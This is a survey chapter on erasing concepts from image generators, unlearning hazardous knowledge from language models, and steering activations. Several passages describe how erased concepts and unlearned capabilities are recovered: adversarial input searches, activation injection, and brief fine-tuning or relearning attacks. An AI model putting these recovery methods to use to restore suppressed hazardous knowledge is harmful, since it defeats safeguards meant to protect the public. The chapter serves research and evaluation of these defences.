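In 2022, the developers of Stable Diffusion released its weights together with a filter for explicit images, which users could easily switch off. For version 2.0 they filtered the training pictures instead and trained the model again, at a cost of about 150,000 hours of computation on graphics processors. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, looked for a cheaper way to change the weights themselves. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept matches

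*ε*(*x_t*) − *η* [*ε*(*x_t*, *c*) − *ε*(*x_t*)]

Both predictions in this target come from the original model, which stays frozen. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one number in the picture without a prompt, and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The guidance signal is 0.3, and with *η* = 1 the copy learns to predict −0.1 for that prompt. The prompt now pushes pictures away from Van Gogh's style. The method needs no training pictures, because the model generates the partly finished ones it trains on. Training takes only 1,000 small updates.

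The choice of which weights to train determines how widely the erasure applies. Cross-attention layers feed the prompt into the image generator, so training only these layers mainly affects prompts that name the concept. The researchers recommend this version, called ESD-x, for erasing the styles of particular artists. ESD-u trains all the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt does not mention it, which is useful for erasing nudity because it often appears unprompted.

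To test style erasure, the researchers showed 13 people five real works by an artist and asked how confident they were, from 1 to 5, that another picture was by the same artist. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21. The average fell to 1.12 after ESD-x, and to 2.22 when the researchers left the weights alone and gave the artist's name as something to avoid.

Given 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the original model generated 796 pictures with exposed body parts, the retrained version 2.0 generated 417, and ESD-u generated 134. Strengthening the erasure by raising *η* from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

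Whole objects were harder to erase. The researchers erased ten object classes one at a time and used an image classifier to check the results. The classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class and to 63.2% on the other nine. When churches were erased, accuracy on churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. The model often removed the crosses and stained glass but kept the building.

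### A least-squares edit for hundreds of concepts

Erased Stable Diffusion needs a training run, and erasing many concepts this way tends to damage the model. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula. A text encoder first turns each word of the prompt into a vector *c*, and two matrices in each cross-attention layer turn *c* into a key and a value. The key helps determine which parts of the picture the word affects, and the value determines what it adds there. For each of these matrices, the editor lists a set *E* of concepts to edit and a set *P* to preserve. The new matrix *W* minimises

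Σ over *E* of ‖*Wc_i* − *v_i*∗‖² + Σ over *P* of ‖*Wc_j* − *W*_old *c_j*‖²

The first sum asks for new outputs for the edited concepts, and the second asks for unchanged outputs for the preserved ones. Let *K* contain the vectors of the edited concepts, *R* the gaps between their desired and current outputs, and *C* the sum of *c_j c_j*ᵀ over the preserved concepts. The change to the matrix is then

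*Δ* = *RK*ᵀ(*C* + *KK*ᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's update, with words in place of the subjects of facts. When the editor changes only one concept *c*, it becomes

*Δ* = *r*(*C*⁻¹*c*)ᵀ / (1 + *q*), where *q* = *c*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*c*

which is a smaller version of ROME's rank-one update, where the divisor is *q* instead of 1 + *q*.

Unlike in ROME, the editor chooses which concepts *C* protects and doesn't have to search for the new value, which is the model's output for a different phrase. To erase an artist's style, the editor gives the artist's name the output for "art". To suppress nudity, the editor gives the word "nudity" the output for an empty prompt. The edit takes less than a minute.

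Reducing bias uses the same formula with a different target. Stable Diffusion drew a woman in 6% of its pictures for "CEO". The method adds multiples of the vectors for "male" and "female" to the vector for "CEO", generates sample pictures, checks the proportion of women, and adjusts the multiples. Once a profession is balanced, the method adds it to the preserved set so that later edits do not disturb it. The average imbalance over about 35 professions fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 means equal numbers of women and men and 1 means only one gender. The results varied widely, with the score falling from 0.92 to 0.06 for carpenters but rising from 0.06 to 0.40 for counsellors.

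Unified Concept Editing did better than ESD-u on the ten object classes. Accuracy on the erased class fell to 2.6%, and accuracy on the other classes was 79.8%, slightly higher than before. It did worse than ESD-u on nudity, removing 49% of the explicit pictures compared with 64%. It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of picture quality. With 500 artists, the Fréchet distance from real photographs rose from about 15 to 72, and pictures matched their prompts much less closely.

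Later papers still use this approach. *Empty SPACE* (2026) applies the update repeatedly to produce a sparse matrix. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses Unified Concept Editing as a baseline because that method works on any model with linear cross-attention matrices.

### Damage to related concepts

The ten object classes, which include a fish, a parachute and a petrol pump, have little in common, so a test on them can miss damage to similar concepts. Early tests of fact editing had the same problem when they checked unrelated facts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. It groups 79 everyday objects into 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture, and combines every object with sizes, colours and materials to produce 5,056 prompts. If "car" has been erased successfully, the model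 should no longer generate red cars but should still generate red buses.

None of the six methods came close to removing only the target concept. According to one automatic checker, the unedited model drew the requested concept for 92.7% of the prompts that erasure should have blocked, and the edited models still did so for between 23.1% and 34.4%. For prompts that should have been unaffected, success fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, with Unified Concept Editing doing best. Erasure did the most damage to concepts closest to the erased one. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, models could no longer draw a blue chair.

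The formula for Unified Concept Editing suggests why these failures occur together. An edit to the word *c* changes the output for another word *c*′ by

*r* × (*c*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*c*′) / (1 + *q*)

The effect therefore depends on how much the two word vectors overlap, after allowing for the preserved concepts. Erasing "bird" may not erase "red bird" because their vectors overlap too little, while erasing "blue couch" damages "blue chair" because their vectors overlap enough. The formula doesn't represent the fact that a red bird is a bird and a chair is not a couch, unless the editor adds these phrases to the lists.

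Erasure also made models attach attributes to the wrong object more often. After benches were erased, for example, a request for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. On prompts like this, the other object took on the erased object's attribute in 35.0% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52.1% to 61.1% of pictures after erasure.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) also found damage and visible flaws in pictures of concepts that resemble the erased one. Adding example pictures to the erasure procedure does not necessarily help. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that doing so can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

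### Gone, or harder to reach

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their erasure method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later tests contradict this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between avoidance, in which the model can still draw the concept but the prompt no longer leads it there, and destruction, in which the model becomes much less likely to draw the concept under any conditions. The pictures look much the same in both cases, because a model draws something coherent even from a meaningless prompt.

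To separate the two, they tested erased models in several ways that do not involve an ordinary prompt. In one test, a program searched for an input that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model finished the picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, in per cent:

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by search | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
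|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO (trains against prompts that restore the concept) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent (directly lowers the concept's likelihood) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All five methods achieved output erasure, but for the first two the concept returned in most pictures once the input changed. Both change only the layers that connect words to pictures, which would explain the return. The methods that resisted the search also did much more damage to unrelated concepts. This damage may account for part of their resistance, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly.

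Passing one test did not guarantee passing the next. STEREO did well against the search but noticeably worse on the picture-completion test. Adding random noise during generation sometimes brought a concept back even in the models that had resisted the search. *VisualErase* (2026) points out that most defences still focus on prompts, although other work has recovered erased concepts without text.

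Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, changed the erased model's activations instead of its inputs or weights. They compared the original model's activations for matched prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a dog, and used a sparse autoencoder to find features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. They then added the original model's response for those features to the erased model's activations. As a control, they added random features with matched values.

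The researchers tried six erasure methods on thirteen concepts and could test 67 of the 78 combinations. In 40 of these, the concept returned clearly more often than with random features. Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations, but artistic styles, copyrighted characters and logos did so in only 14 of 39. These counts are somewhat generous because they use the better of two ways of choosing the layers, judged on the same test scenes. When the researchers fixed the procedure in advance and generated new pictures for the cat concept, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none for random features.

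The added activations also contain information about cats, so a cat reappearing in the image does not prove that the erased model had kept any such information itself. The same activations could produce a concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Some recoveries were also incomplete, and the images showed cat fur but no cat. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased models retain, but their results show that the later stages of these models can still turn suitable activations into the erased object.

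A small amount of fine-tuning can also restore erased concepts, according to earlier work cited by Shi and colleagues. Given these studies, the common methods probably don't erase concepts permanently, although some make concepts much harder to recover than others do. Erasing hazardous knowledge from language models raises the same problem, with more at stake.

### Styles, and concepts inside other concepts

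Some concepts are hard to erase because their boundaries are unclear. In the study of artistic styles, people rated how convincing images were as one artist's work. The artist's real works averaged only 3.85 out of 5. The original model's imitations scored 3.21, slightly higher than the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. A method that removes everything resembling one artist must therefore also remove part of other artists' styles. When ESD-u erased Van Gogh's style, for example, it also weakened related features in other artists' work.

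The lack of a boundary also makes success difficult to measure. Shi and colleagues' detector recognised Monet's style in only 47% of the unedited model's imitations. Their method seemed to bring back the style of Georges Seurat, who painted with small dots, but in the two cases they checked further, the result was sensitive to whether "pointillism" was among the possible labels. The method may have brought back the technique that Seurat shared with other painters.

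Other concepts are general and cover many specific ones. When Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and other vehicles still produced a vehicle in 91.6% to 95.4% of pictures, compared with 95.7% before. Erasing every variant of an object worked much better one variant at a time. Models still drew bears after all 63 variants of "teddy bear" were erased together, but none did after the variants were erased in sequence. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) instead groups related concepts under a shared category and erases each group together, while trying to preserve the category itself. This works less well for concepts without a shared category.

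Erasing a concept from a model's representations can also damage abilities that depend on it. Part of speech, such as noun or verb, is involved in almost everything a language model does with a word. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove it from the input to every layer of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, working from first to last because each erasure changes what later layers receive. In the version with 7 billion weights, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. LEACE is designed to change the activations as little as possible, so much of this loss probably comes from removing the concept itself. A more precise eraser could not avoid that part of the damage, because the model uses part of speech to predict text.

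## Removing a capability from a language model

A language model that stops answering questions about dangerous viruses may still have the knowledge to answer them, just as an image generator that stops drawing cars on request may still be able to draw them. This matters more for the language model, because someone might recover the knowledge and misuse it. When the model fails to answer, it may be refusing, its knowledge may be suppressed, or it may lack the knowledge.

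### Refusing, suppressing and lacking

A refusing model declines to give an answer it could otherwise produce. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training leaves the knowledge in the weights. A model with a suppressed capability gives wrong or garbled answers to ordinary questions, but its weights still hold most of the information needed to answer correctly. A model lacks a capability if its weights hold no more information about the subject than the weights of a model that never trained on it.

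A multiple-choice test can't distinguish the last two cases, because with four options both models score about 25%. One way to distinguish them is to train a probe to pick the right option from the model's activations. If the probe works on new questions, the model still represents the answer internally. A failure is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that later layers can use, as the LEACE example showed. Another way is to reword the questions or change their format, since a model that lacks the knowledge should fail in every format.

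The third test is relearning, which measures how much further training brings the skill back. Training on unrelated text is especially informative. An encyclopedia article about a castle cannot teach virology, so if a model's virology score rises after such training, the knowledge was probably there all along. These are the results to expect:

| Test | Refusing | Suppressed | Lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
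| Ordinary question | Refusal | Wrong or garbled answer | Wrong answer |
| Probe on activations | Finds the answer | May find the answer | Does no better than chance |
| Reworded question | Often gets the answer | Sometimes gets the answer | Does not help |
| Training on unrelated text | Often restores the answer | Often restores the answer | Has no effect |
| Training on the subject | Works quickly | Works quickly | Works as slowly as in a model that never saw the subject |

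Any model can learn virology from enough virology papers, so in the last row, "lacking" a capability is a matter of how much training the model would need to learn it. The natural comparison is a model trained from scratch without the material.

### WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge

Researchers cannot publish a test of real weapons instructions, so in *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to hazardous knowledge but do not contain it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts checked each one, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

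The team held back 122 biology questions that it considered too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems to be a reasonable proxy. Building a weapon takes much more than answering separate questions, so a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, though a low score is better evidence that it would be of little help.

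Some questions are also easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. For about a third of the questions, three language models all chose the right answer without seeing the question. A model could therefore score well above 25% with little knowledge of the subject.

Researchers usually also measure side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics, and MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies in conversation.

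### Disturbing one layer

Along with the test, Li and colleagues introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text, *x_f*, and harmless text, *x_r*. Let *h* be the copy's activations at one chosen layer and *h*₀ those of the original model. In its current form, RMU minimises

‖*h*(*x_f*) − *c u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(*x_r*) − *h*₀(*x_r*)‖²

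where *u* is a random vector, and *c* and *α* are numbers that set the strength of the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point. If two hazardous passages have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the target is (6, 8), perfect training would give both of them (6, 8), and later layers could no longer tell them apart. The second term holds the activations for harmless text steady.

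The March 2024 version, then called CUT, used a more meaningful target. The target was the original activations shifted by the difference between those for "You are a novice at penetration testing" and those for the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice". The program changed the weights of only three layers, which made the method practical even for a model with 34 billion weights.

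In that version, Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. The larger model, Yi, fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on biology and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. An automated search for adversarial prompts extracted the answers to two test questions from the original Yi within 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the edited model after 2,500.

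The edit was less precise than the MMLU average suggests. Scores on college biology held up, but those on virology and computer security fell sharply. The harmless training text came from Wikipedia articles, which gave little information about how to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also collected ordinary biology papers to use as harmless text, but the method worked better with text unlike the hazardous material, because such text did not reteach that material to the model. They did not apply the method to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

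*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the weight changes RMU learns are not interpretable, and proposes holding chosen sparse-autoencoder features at fixed values instead. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) keeps RMU's approach but tries to disturb only selected features.

### Training an expert to write like a novice

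*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht, Marks and Bau, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which sets a target for the model's output, whereas RMU sets one only for its activations. ELM adapts a method that Gandikota's team had used to train image generators against their own guidance.

For each hazardous text, the original model predicts the next token *t* three times: with no introduction, after a sentence that presents the writer as a novice in the subject, and after one that presents the writer as an expert. The target for the edited model is

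log *P*_erased(*t*) = log *P*(*t*) + *η* [log *P*(*t* | novice) − log *P*(*t* | expert)] + a constant

where *η* sets the strength and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers also used ELM to remove knowledge of Harry Potter, which makes a harmless example. Suppose the text is "Harry's owl is called" and the only candidates are "Hedwig" and "Max", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The expert introduction changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, and the novice introduction to 0.3 and 0.7. With *η* = 1, "Hedwig" gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.27 and "Max" gets 0.2 × 0.7/0.1 = 1.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.16 and 0.84, so the edited model learns to prefer the wrong name.

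A second training goal keeps the output unchanged on safe text. Smaller models need a third to keep their writing fluent, but the two largest models in the tests did as well without it. ELM trains low-rank adapters on the early layers, where the researchers found them most precise. These are the scores in per cent:

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
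| Zephyr (7 billion weights) | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | None | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 |

RMU and ELM perform nearly equally on Zephyr, the model Li and colleagues used for most of their reported results, but ELM is clearly better on Llama 3. RMU may need more careful tuning for each new model, and Gandikota and colleagues give insufficient tuning as a possible explanation for its weak result on Harry Potter.

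ELM also disturbs the model's later layers less than RMU does. On hazardous text, both methods produce unusual activations in the early layers, but the size of the activations returns to normal by the middle layers with ELM and stays abnormal to the end with RMU. This may explain why Zephyr wrote more fluently after ELM than after RMU. The text an edited model produces still does not always make sense. One model responded to an adversarial prompt about bioweapons by writing about a Japanese band. ELM also somewhat reduced accuracy on safe subjects close to the erased ones.

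Probes did little better than chance at every layer after ELM, and adversarial prompts failed even after 5,000 steps of optimisation. Models edited with RMU or ELM therefore seem to lack the knowledge, judging by the first two tests.

### What further training brings back

RMU, by contrast, holds up poorly against relearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology or hacking, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Other methods also do badly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that rigorous tests of leading methods recovered more than 88% of the removed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as a hidden reason that harmless training can restore removed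 knowledge.

The design of RMU suggests why the probes were misleading. The method changes the weights of only three layers. Hazardous text then produces useless activations, so a probe finds nothing, but a small correction to the edited layers could let the untouched ones work as before. Probes measure what a model computes on a given input, but whether a capability is gone depends on what the weights can still compute after a small change. ELM also leaves the later layers untouched, so its good probe results are not strong evidence of removal either.

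In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. MaxEnt worked well at first, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens about the removed subjects mostly reversed its effect.

### Leaving the text out

A developer can avoid the problem by removing hazardous text from the training data before training starts. This needs no interpretability, and it is the baseline for judging the other methods. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology in the training data and some without it.

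The filter flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The stronger version of the filter removes all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. A weaker version passes some of them to a small classifier and keeps those the classifier labels harmless. Even when the classifier checked every flagged document, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

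The biology score on WMDP fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weaker one. On questions whose answers models could not guess without seeing the question, it fell from 43.2% to about 34%. These scores are higher than those after RMU or ELM. But when the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

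O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, is applied after training and scrambles the model's activations for hazardous text. It beat filtering on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not a very large amount of training. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding enough good text, not paying for the computation.

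Even with better filters, a filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both supplied text and further training.

The other limit of filtering is that it appears to work for precise facts that occur in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering fails in these cases because a model can show such tendencies without any specific knowledge.

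### Choosing where knowledge will sit

Filtering the training data also removes the knowledge for people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers. Giving them the knowledge while withholding it from other users requires training two separate models. Any document that the filter misses also trains the whole network. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the text but controls which weights it can change. For each piece of training text, a program calculates the gradient, which is a set of numbers describing how each weight should change to reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks part of the gradient so that text about a chosen subject mainly trains a reserved part of the network. After training, the developer sets the weights in that part to zero.

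This reverses the usual order of interpretability research. Researchers decide in advance where the model will hold a skill, instead of searching for it in a finished model. This also addresses the problem that several subnetworks can each perform a task, because training on the subject is unlikely to develop the skill outside the chosen place.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published an improved version in December 2025, developed mainly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. The original method stopped the error signal inside the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights, and it let the chosen subject change some weights outside the reserved part. Selective gradient masking calculates the full gradient as usual and deletes the unwanted updates just before they take effect:

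| Training text | Reserved part during the calculation | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the chosen subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as something else | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The procedure in the second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part. The procedure in the third row helps the method work when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If they had instead filtered out only the labelled Spanish text, the model would have learned Spanish from all 144 million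 unlabelled tokens.

The likely reason is that the labelled text first makes the reserved part good at Spanish. The gradient for unlabelled Spanish text is then largest in that part, so most of the new learning goes there too. Gradient measurements supported this explanation. The share of Spanish that leaked into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, although all these models are tiny by current standards.

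In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. They compared this method with filtering the training data. A weak filter removed articles about biology, and a strict one also removed articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each loss in ability as an amount of training computation. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model reaches the same level with 38% less computation.

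| Method | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on other subjects | Tokens of training needed to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models trained on other subjects in the time they would have spent on biology. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter (a penalty of 99%, compared with 95% and 96%) and damaged neighbouring subjects less than the strict filter did. In the same test, an RMU-edited model regained its biology after 13 million tokens, a seventh as many as the masked model needed.

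The masked model may resist relearning partly because it is a slightly worse model overall. When the researchers compared it with filtered models stopped early at the same general ability, its later relearning resembled that of the weakly filtered model. It still resisted relearning far better than the RMU model. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not whether they could help with a dangerous task, because models this small do too poorly on WMDP for that test to be useful.

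### Several versions of one model

In principle, masking gives a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. But in the standard setup, even the complete model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Blocking fewer of the updates reduced that penalty to 30%, though it also made removal less effective, lowering the safer model's biology penalty from 99% to 88%. Isolating a subject more strictly leaves the rest of the network less able to help the model learn it.

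Roland and colleagues developed a method called GRAM, which adds a small module to every MLP block for each sensitive subject. Text about virology, for example, always updates the virology module and, in their main experiment, also updates the shared weights half of the time. General text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module, so that the shared weights work with or without one. The developer can then switch each module on or off for different users.

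Tests of GRAM covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. In a model with 800 million weights, GRAM performed close to five models trained separately on filtered data, on both the kept and the removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute. It added at most 10% to the active weights in the MLP blocks. When fine-tuned on the removed subjects, the model resisted relearning them about as well as models trained on filtered data. The gap in performance between kept and removed subjects widened with model size, in tests of up to 5 billion weights, as it did with filtering.

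GRAM's advantage was clearest when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues express ability as the share of normal training that would produce the same result, so a lower number means better removal. With half the labels missing, the model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

With complete labels, a simpler approach did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text and then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each subject. This also keeps sensitive knowledge out of the shared weights, without gradient routing. It generally did worse than GRAM when several adapters were on at once, and they do not know why. They also do not know whether either method would still work after the later training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Neither method can cleanly separate skills that overlap heavily, such as defending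 a computer system and attacking it.

### Can unlearning after training be deep?

Researchers disagree about whether the failures of RMU and similar methods reflect a basic limit or only the methods tried so far. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports the pessimistic conclusion that unlearning is no more robust than safety fine-tuning, because both mostly hide knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also think it is hard to change a model's knowledge deeply after training. They cite earlier work that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. The large gap between RMU and filtering in the Wikipedia test supports this view.

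Researchers have begun to explain why relearning is so fast, and their explanations suggest remedies. Research described in the survey found that one common unlearning method leaves the weights at a sharp minimum, where the small changes made by relearning are enough to undo the unlearning. Training the model towards a flatter region makes the unlearning harder to reverse.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues instead that unlearning is easily reversed because existing methods separate hazardous from harmless text mainly along the dominant components of the activations, where further training readily undoes the changes. Changes along minor components mostly survive. After relearning, models treated with a method that uses both kinds of component scored markedly lower on WMDP's cybersecurity questions than models treated with earlier methods, and the new method preserved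 general abilities. Guo and colleagues similarly found, in experiments on athletes and their sports, that edits to the layers that look up a fact were harder to undo than edits elsewhere.

These results show that choosing where to intervene can make unlearning more durable. They do not yet show that unlearning can match filtering, because a method can be much harder to reverse than RMU and still leave most of the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, so a researcher could test this directly by applying an unlearning method to the unfiltered version and measuring whether restoring its biology knowledge takes as much training as teaching that knowledge to the filtered version.

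## Steering a running model, compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. Unlike the methods for removing a capability, it doesn't change the weights, so an operator can strengthen, weaken or withdraw the change at any time. But a user who wants a formal reply can ask for one in the prompt, so steering is useful only where it works better than a prompt or a little fine-tuning.

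### A vector for formality

Most steering vectors come from two sets of texts that differ in one trait. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs prompts such as "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activations *h* at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

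*v* = average *h* for formal texts − average *h* for informal texts

On later runs, the program replaces *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Here is an example with two made-up activations per text:

| Text | Activations | Reading (*v* · *h*) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal 1 | (5, 1) | 19 |
| Formal 2 | (7, 3) | 25 |
| Informal 1 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Informal 2 | (3, 4) | 8 |

The average activations are (6, 2) for formal text and (2, 3) for casual text, so *v* is (4, −1). Suppose a new prompt produces (2, 2), which has a reading of 6. With *α* = 1, the activations become (6, 1) and the reading rises to 23, close to the formal average of 22. A negative *α* would make the reply more casual. With *α* = 3, the activations become (14, −1) and the reading rises to 57, more than twice that of any text in the sample. Later layers may never have received activations like these during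 training, which would explain why strong steering tends to produce bad text.

The vector includes every average difference between the two sets. A professional email and a message to a friend also differ in recipient and probably length, so a vector built only from such pairs might push the model towards business email. Using more varied pairs reduces this problem.

### Named features and the Golden Gate Bridge

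A researcher who subtracts averages has to choose the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead supplies a long list of directions to choose from. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it with two equations:

*z* = σ(*xW*_enc + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *zW*_dec + *b*_dec

The first equation turns the model's activations *x* into a much longer list *z* of feature activations, and the second uses *z* to compute *x̂*, an approximation of *x*. Training minimises the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² plus a penalty on the number of active features. Each feature *f* has a direction *d_f*, a row of *W*_dec. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers usually have a language model label them.

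To steer, the operator sets one feature to a chosen value *α*, leaves the others alone, and adds back the part of *x* that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The whole procedure reduces to

*x*′ = *x* + (*α* − *z_f*) *d_f*

Setting a feature's activation to a chosen value is also vector addition. If the activation is 2 and the operator sets it to 10, the program adds eight times the feature's direction.

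Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted such features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic amplified this feature and briefly let the public talk to the resulting model. In examples from Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

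The demonstration confirmed that the feature could make the model talk about the bridge, much as switching on units in an image generator could produce doors. The steering also had poor specificity, because the bridge appeared in most replies, whatever the question.

### AxBench

A prompt can also make a model mention a bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which expressed it. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

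A judge model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, answered the original request, and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept in existing text, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

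| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained on the examples) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The mean difference was slightly better than a prompted model at detecting a concept but far worse at producing a good reply that included it. A direction can therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it works poorly for steering.

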